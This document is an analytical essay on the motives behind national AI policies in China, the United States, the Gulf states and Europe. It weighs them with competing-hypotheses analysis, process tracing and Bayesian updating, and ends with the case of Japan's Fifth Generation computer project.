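The chip agreements point to a second motive, closer ties to Washington. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under preliminary terms that Reuters reported at the time, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own.

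A government seeking self-reliance would not want foreign companies to control four-fifths of the chips on its soil. These terms make more sense if Abu Dhabi wants rent from American companies and a reason for Washington to defend it. But giving up Chinese suppliers is weaker evidence of political loyalty than it seems, because American officials made it a condition of getting Nvidia's chips, and a purely commercial company might have accepted the same condition.

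Washington has also kept control of the chip supply. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. For G42, this was about a third of its annual share under the preliminary terms. The November 2026 rule keeps licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Domestic control is a plausible third motive. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, was an Emirati spying tool. The app's developers denied this. Domestic control may explain some of what the police and intelligence services buy, but it explains much less well a campus where American companies would use most of the chips. Monitoring around 11 million people doesn't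 require anything so large.

Abu Dhabi has also given models away. In 2023 its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B with open weights, and within days it dropped a royalty on commercial use. Abu Dhabi was more directly involved in this release than the Chinese state was in DeepSeek's release of R1, because a government-funded institute built Falcon. Yet hardly anyone called Falcon an attack on OpenAI. The likeliest motives were prestige and attracting researchers, and observers should consider the same motives when a Chinese company releases a model with open weights.

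### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union plans to build AI "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five of them. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, as reported by Xinhua. That €30 billion is roughly a twentieth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI in 2026.

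European officials give two main reasons for the project: autonomy and industrial policy. Autonomy fits the self-reliance explanation, because European companies and governments rent much of their computing power from American cloud providers, and Washington could restrict their access. On industrial policy, Abiri cites the Commission's AI plan of April 2025, which emphasises competitiveness and aims to make Europe "a global leader" in AI.

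The choice of chips helps to separate strategic from commercial motives. Europe makes essential chip-making machines but has no large-scale alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, so the gigafactories will probably depend on American hardware. They would protect Europe if an American cloud company cut off its service, but not if Washington blocked chip exports. China has accepted delays to its AI companies to build up domestic chip makers. Europe has made no comparable sacrifice, which suggests that it wants autonomy but is less willing than China to give up growth for it.

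The choice of sites also suggests that the EU wants more than independence. When the Commission asked for proposals in 2025, it received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. National governments want the jobs and investment, much as Chinese provinces do. A union that cared only about independence might put all the money into one or two very large centres, wherever power was cheapest and construction fastest. Spreading seven centres across the continent makes more sense as industrial policy, or as a compromise to get many governments to agree.

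The rules on ownership and access will be better evidence of the EU's motives than the speeches. If the EU excludes American cloud companies even when they offer more computing power for the same money, it will be paying extra for autonomy. If it lets them take part as ordinary investors, growth will look like the stronger motive.

### Comparing the evidence

| Explanation | China | United States | Gulf states | Europe |
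|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, version A (rival's AI companies) | Weak: free models hurt American labs, but no known order or payment makes that the aim | Partial: chip controls deliberately slow Chinese AI companies, with security as the stated reason | Very weak: MGX owns shares in American labs | No sign of it |
| Damage, version B (rival's knowledge workers) | Very weak: Beijing promotes AI in its own offices | Very weak: American workers face the same products | No sign of it | No sign of it |
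| Security | Strong for police and army purchases, weak for open models | Strong for the 2022 controls, mixed for later chip sales | Moderate: ties to Washington and some domestic surveillance | Weak |
| Self-reliance | Strong: chip funds and refusal of Nvidia chips | Moderate: terms of the Intel stake | Weak: dependence on American chips and licences | Moderate: European computing centres, but foreign chips |
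| Growth | Strong: adoption targets and guidance funds | Moderate: deregulation and export support | Strong: income after oil | Strong: competitiveness and competition for sites |
| Prestige | Moderate: Xi's offers to poorer countries | Moderate: exports meant to make American AI the world standard | Moderate: Falcon and Humain's ambitions | Weak: talk of global leadership |
| Commercial | Strong for the first open releases | Strong for the H20 and H200 reversals | Moderate: stakes in competing labs | Unclear until the EU settles ownership |

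## Combining the evidence without fooling oneself

People who agree on every fact about chip funds, licences and speeches can still disagree about why China gives AI models away, because they combine the facts differently. Most of the evidence fits several explanations, so the tempting method of starting with a favourite and collecting evidence that fits it soon makes any of them look well supported. Three procedures offer some protection against this, and they suit different situations.

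### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known procedure comes from the CIA. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, brought together articles written for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable explanations, preferably with people who disagree.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including evidence that ought to exist but is missing.
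3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each explanation.
4. Remove the items that fit every explanation equally well.
5. Compare the explanations, looking mainly for evidence against each.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
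8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Evidence is useful only if it fits one explanation better than another. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. In the Chinese case, step 4 would remove the national AI plans, most of the subsidies and the low prices. It would keep Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips, because that fits the self-reliance explanation much better than version A of the damage explanation.

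Experiments give little reason to think that the full procedure makes analysts more accurate. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested 50 British intelligence analysts, after giving a random half of them a half-day of training in the method. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, so the problem had a correct answer.

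Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained ones who gave an answer. Only 3 of the trained analysts took account of the tribes' sizes, while 13 of the untrained ones did. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, and only 5 followed the method's rule of relying solely on evidence against each tribe. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and real intelligence problems are messier. But Dhami and colleagues reasonably doubt that a method that didn't help with a neat problem would do better with a messy one.

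Later experiments have been no more encouraging. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case and taught them either this method or general facts about bias. The students applied the method poorly, and neither group showed the bias it is meant to reduce. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with relevant training to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the prosecution, and using the method made no significant difference to this bias.

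The procedure is still useful early in an inquiry, when nobody has listed the alternatives, and for showing colleagues where they disagree. It is a poor way to reach a final answer because it gives no guidance on how likely each explanation was to begin with. An analyst using it would start by treating an attack on a rival's economy and a company's search for customers as equally likely, although the second is far more common.

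### Evidence an explanation needs, and evidence only it would produce

Political scientists who study single decisions use process tracing. They follow the events step by step and ask what evidence should exist if each explanation were true. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test, and the table shows how they apply to the claim that Beijing planned DeepSeek's release of R1.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If a good search finds nothing | Example |
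|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim is in serious trouble | Officials knew about the release in advance |
| Smoking gun | The claim is almost certainly true | The claim is slightly weaker | An order to publish R1 so that American labs would lose revenue |
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker | Subsidies for open-source AI |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false | Complete records of how DeepSeek and officials made the decision |

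A hoop test checks for evidence that an explanation requires, while a smoking gun is evidence that hardly anything else would produce. People commonly confuse the two. If officials knew about R1 in advance, the claim that they were involved in its release would pass its hoop test, but a regulator might have known about the release without being involved.

The evidence on this test is incomplete. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. So senior officials knew of the company before R1 made it famous, but the meeting doesn't show that they knew what it was about to publish. The claim hasn't clearly failed, but China's leaders seemed surprised by what followed, which is hard to explain if they had planned the release as an attack.

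Process tracing works best for one decision by a known actor, when records or witnesses might settle the matter. It helps less when the evidence is only weakly suggestive, as most of it is in the argument about Chinese models.

### Putting numbers on it

Bayesian reasoning is designed for evidence that makes an explanation more or less likely without proving it or ruling it out. According to the CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, most new evidence in intelligence work is of this kind. An analyst starts with the odds of one explanation against another, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second, so a ratio above 1 favours the first.

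Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, have worked out how to apply this to historical and political evidence, most fully in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022). They advise researchers to imagine a world where one explanation is true, ask how surprising the evidence would be there, and do the same for its rival. On their account, Van Evera's tests are extreme cases of the same calculation.

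This example compares the claim that Beijing planned open release to damage American labs with the claim that firms chose open release and Beijing endorsed it. The numbers are judgements, not measurements. The starting odds of a plan are 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance.

| Evidence | Probability if Beijing planned it | Probability if firms chose it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a plan after this evidence |
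|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release came before endorsement | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Later subsidies | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 13% |
| State academy's text on dependence | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 18% |
| Export draft of October 2026 | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 8% |

After these updates, the chance of a plan is 8 per cent. But someone who sees the export draft as a step towards charging captive users might think it slightly more likely if Beijing had a plan. Changing the draft's likelihood ratio from 0.4 to 1.5 raises the result to 25 per cent. Someone else might start with even odds instead.

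| Starting odds of a plan | Draft counts against a plan (0.4) | Draft is a step towards charging captive users (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8% | 25% |
| Even | 26% | 57% |

The first three pieces of evidence contribute almost nothing to this spread. Their ratios multiply to 0.9, so together they barely change the odds. Changing the starting odds from 1:4 to 1:1 multiplies the result by 4, and changing the reading of the draft multiplies it by 3.75. Two people who disagree would therefore make more progress by discussing how often governments have organised attacks of this kind, and what the draft means, than by arguing about subsidies.

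Both readings of the draft look too strong. A ratio of 0.4 would make the draft fairly good evidence against a plan, but the draft gives new open releases automatic licences, which an attacker could accept. A ratio of 0.8 seems fairer and gives 15 per cent from the lower starting odds. A ratio of 1.5 is harder to defend, because the draft lets companies keep giving their weights away.

Evidence from the same source needs care because it can be counted more than once. Suppose ten newspapers quote the state academy's text on dependence, and a reader counts each article as new evidence with a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio is about 58, which raises the chance of a plan from 20 to 94 per cent, although all ten articles rely on a single document. Otzipka and Volbert cite earlier research in which people using Heuer's method also double-counted evidence.

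Less obvious overlaps have the same effect. A reader may see the export draft as a step towards charging captive users only because they got that idea from the academy's text. The draft then adds no new evidence, so its ratio should be 1, and the result falls from 25 to 18 per cent. The reader can check for this by asking how surprising the second item would be to someone who already knew about the first.

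The example also leaves out other possibilities. Beijing might have planned open release for prestige, or it might have had no plan at first but kept the releases going once it saw the harm to American labs. If the two claims in the example have a combined probability of only 60 per cent, an 8 per cent chance within that pair is about 5 per cent overall. Bayesian weighing suits a dispute between a few clearly stated explanations. The decimal places in its results mean very little, and its main benefit is to show where people disagree.

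### How people misread intentions

A calculation based on bad judgements will give a bad result, and one common mistake in judging foreign governments is to see a plan in a coincidence. R1 came out on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Associated Press that the timing was political. He may be right, but almost any date that month would have looked significant to somebody. Washington had announced new chip controls the week before, OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project the next day, and the Chinese New Year holiday began a week later.

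*Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), another chapter of Heuer's book, describes how wartime Londoners developed theories about where German bombs would fall and chose where to live accordingly. A study after the war found that the pattern was close to random. The chapter adds that analysts overestimate how far other governments follow a coherent plan, partly because a plan makes a better story than blunders and bargaining. Robert Jervis had proposed much the same in 1968. An MIT OpenCourseWare summary of his hypotheses includes the tendency to see other states' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is.

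Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* describes a case from the late 1880s, when the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa. Their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy, so both became more suspicious. A Chinese city that subsidises an AI company to compete with another city can easily cause the same misunderstanding.

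People also infer intentions from effects, because they expect large effects to have large causes. A national strategy therefore seems a more likely explanation for the fall in share prices that followed R1 than a research company's decision to publish a model. People make a similar mistake when they infer intentions from capabilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. American officials who treat DeepSeek as an arm of the Chinese state may be making the same mistake.

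Mirror-imaging means assuming that others think as we do. Jervis quotes the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper's view that Neville Chamberlain, a former businessman, couldn't believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from himself and so assumed Hitler wanted peace too. Jervis adds that many other British politicians don't fit this account. With AI, someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may assume that Beijing is racing towards it. An investor who would never give away a valuable product may assume that anyone who does has a hidden purpose.

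A related error is to explain our own actions by our circumstances and other people's by their character. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) gives Israel's failure to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973 as an example. The Israeli military relied on negative stereotypes of Arab armies and underestimated the pressure on Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to attack. The error can therefore lead analysts to miss a threat as well as to imagine one. In AI, the same error leads Americans to describe their own chip controls as a response to danger and Chinese price cuts as aggression, when a price war within China would explain the cuts.

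Heuer points out in his chapter on competing hypotheses that a well-planned deception leaves few traces, so analysts shouldn't rule it out just because they have seen no sign of it. But they can't count the lack of evidence in its favour either, since a search that finds nothing is, if anything, weak evidence against a secret plan. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts took the absence of clear evidence of banned weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them, so neither finding evidence nor failing to find it could have changed their minds.

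Finally, some people's work depends on finding threats. Jervis describes an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He suggests that diplomats similarly learn to notice aggression, which makes them less likely to miss an aggressor but more likely to see one who isn't there. The mock expert witnesses in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment leaned towards their side after reading only a case file. A congressional committee on China, an AI company seeking protection from competitors and a ministry seeking a larger budget all have much stronger reasons to lean towards a side. They may still be right, but their agreement deserves less weight than a statement that goes against the speaker's interests.

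Knowing about these errors isn't enough to avoid them. The Center for the Study of Intelligence compares them to optical illusions, which remain convincing even to someone who knows how they work.

### Can anyone know what a state intends?

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments use to judge an adversary's intentions. She examined British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with their opponents, and on information that fitted what they already believed. Reagan's view of Soviet intentions, for example, changed considerably as he got to know Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence services relied more on counts of the adversary's weapons, which they had the staff and equipment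 to track.

Neither presidents nor agencies consistently gave most weight to the actions that scholars consider most revealing, such as concessions that require real sacrifice. If the same habits persist, presidents will judge China's AI policy by how their meetings with Xi went, while agencies will count chips, data centres and downloads. The agencies' figures may be accurate and still be weak evidence of motive, since a country needs chips and data centres for almost any purpose.

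Sebastian Rosato, another political scientist, doubts that better habits would help much. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (*International Security*), Rosato argues that states can't observe each other's intentions, which exist only in people's minds. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as speeches, ideology and military spending, and a hostile state can often produce the same evidence as a peaceful one. Even a correct reading may become outdated, because leaders change their minds or lose power. Rosato concludes that great powers can rarely be confident that others' intentions are benign.

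Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and other scholars replied in the same journal. They argued largely that governments can act sensibly on probabilities without being close to certain, and that a state provides real information when it gives up something valuable, even if some doubt remains. This seems right for questions about AI. An official deciding whether to restrict Chinese models would find it useful to know that the chance of a planned attack was nearer 10 per cent than 60.

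Rosato's point about change is harder to answer. Patell and Guest make a similar point about signals of restraint, which may become unreliable when leaders change or a state grows much more powerful. The reasons Chinese companies opened their models in 2025 are therefore a weaker guide to what Beijing will want in 2030. Rosato's scepticism also applies to accusations. If outsiders lack the access to be confident that China means well, they should also be cautious about claiming to know that it means harm.

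### Japan's Fifth Generation project

One can check these methods against an old alarm whose outcome is known. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, which would reason with stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. Its planners wanted to raise productivity in offices and services, help an ageing society and show that Japan could do original research instead of improving other countries' inventions. These goals mainly fit the growth and prestige explanations.

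Many Americans saw the project as a threat. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan intended to dominate a new industry that would sell knowledge, and urged the United States to respond with its own national effort. Feigenbaum knew the technology extremely well. He had also helped found companies that sold "expert systems", programs built on the same idea of stored knowledge, so he stood to gain if Washington took the warning seriously.

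A careful analyst in 1983 could have found reasons to doubt that the project was a bid to dominate the world's knowledge industries. Such a bid needed a great deal of money, which makes the budget a hoop test. The project spent about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million, over its ten years, while IBM alone spent several times that on research and development every year. The Japanese computer companies lent researchers but were reluctant to invest much of their own money. MITI had also presented the plans to foreign experts at a conference in Tokyo in 1981, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted to take foreign competitors by surprise.

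The other side had a strong recent precedent. MITI had organised a joint research project on chips from 1976 to 1980, and Japanese companies had then taken much of the world market for memory chips. Jervis observes that analogies sway people most easily when they draw on recent events that had serious consequences for their own country. The precedent was a good reason to raise the starting odds that Japan would succeed in computers, but weaker evidence that Japan wanted to damage the American economy.

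The project produced working parallel computers and a programming language for them, but it didn't come close to building the planned machines that could converse and translate. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners, and many people saw this as a sign of failure.

The American response was larger than the Japanese project that helped prompt it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade, partly on a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such cooperation easier. Supporters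 of Strategic Computing used the Japanese project to win funding, though the military had its own reasons to want better computers. Like the Japanese project, Strategic Computing fell well short of its goals for machine intelligence.

The failure of the Fifth Generation doesn't prove that its aims were harmless, since a hostile project can fail too. Hindsight also makes the case easier to judge. A method that treated every alarm as false would have done well on it but badly on memory chips. Intel stopped making its main type of memory chip in 1985 under pressure from Japanese competition, and American trade officials later found that Japanese companies had been dumping chips in the United States.
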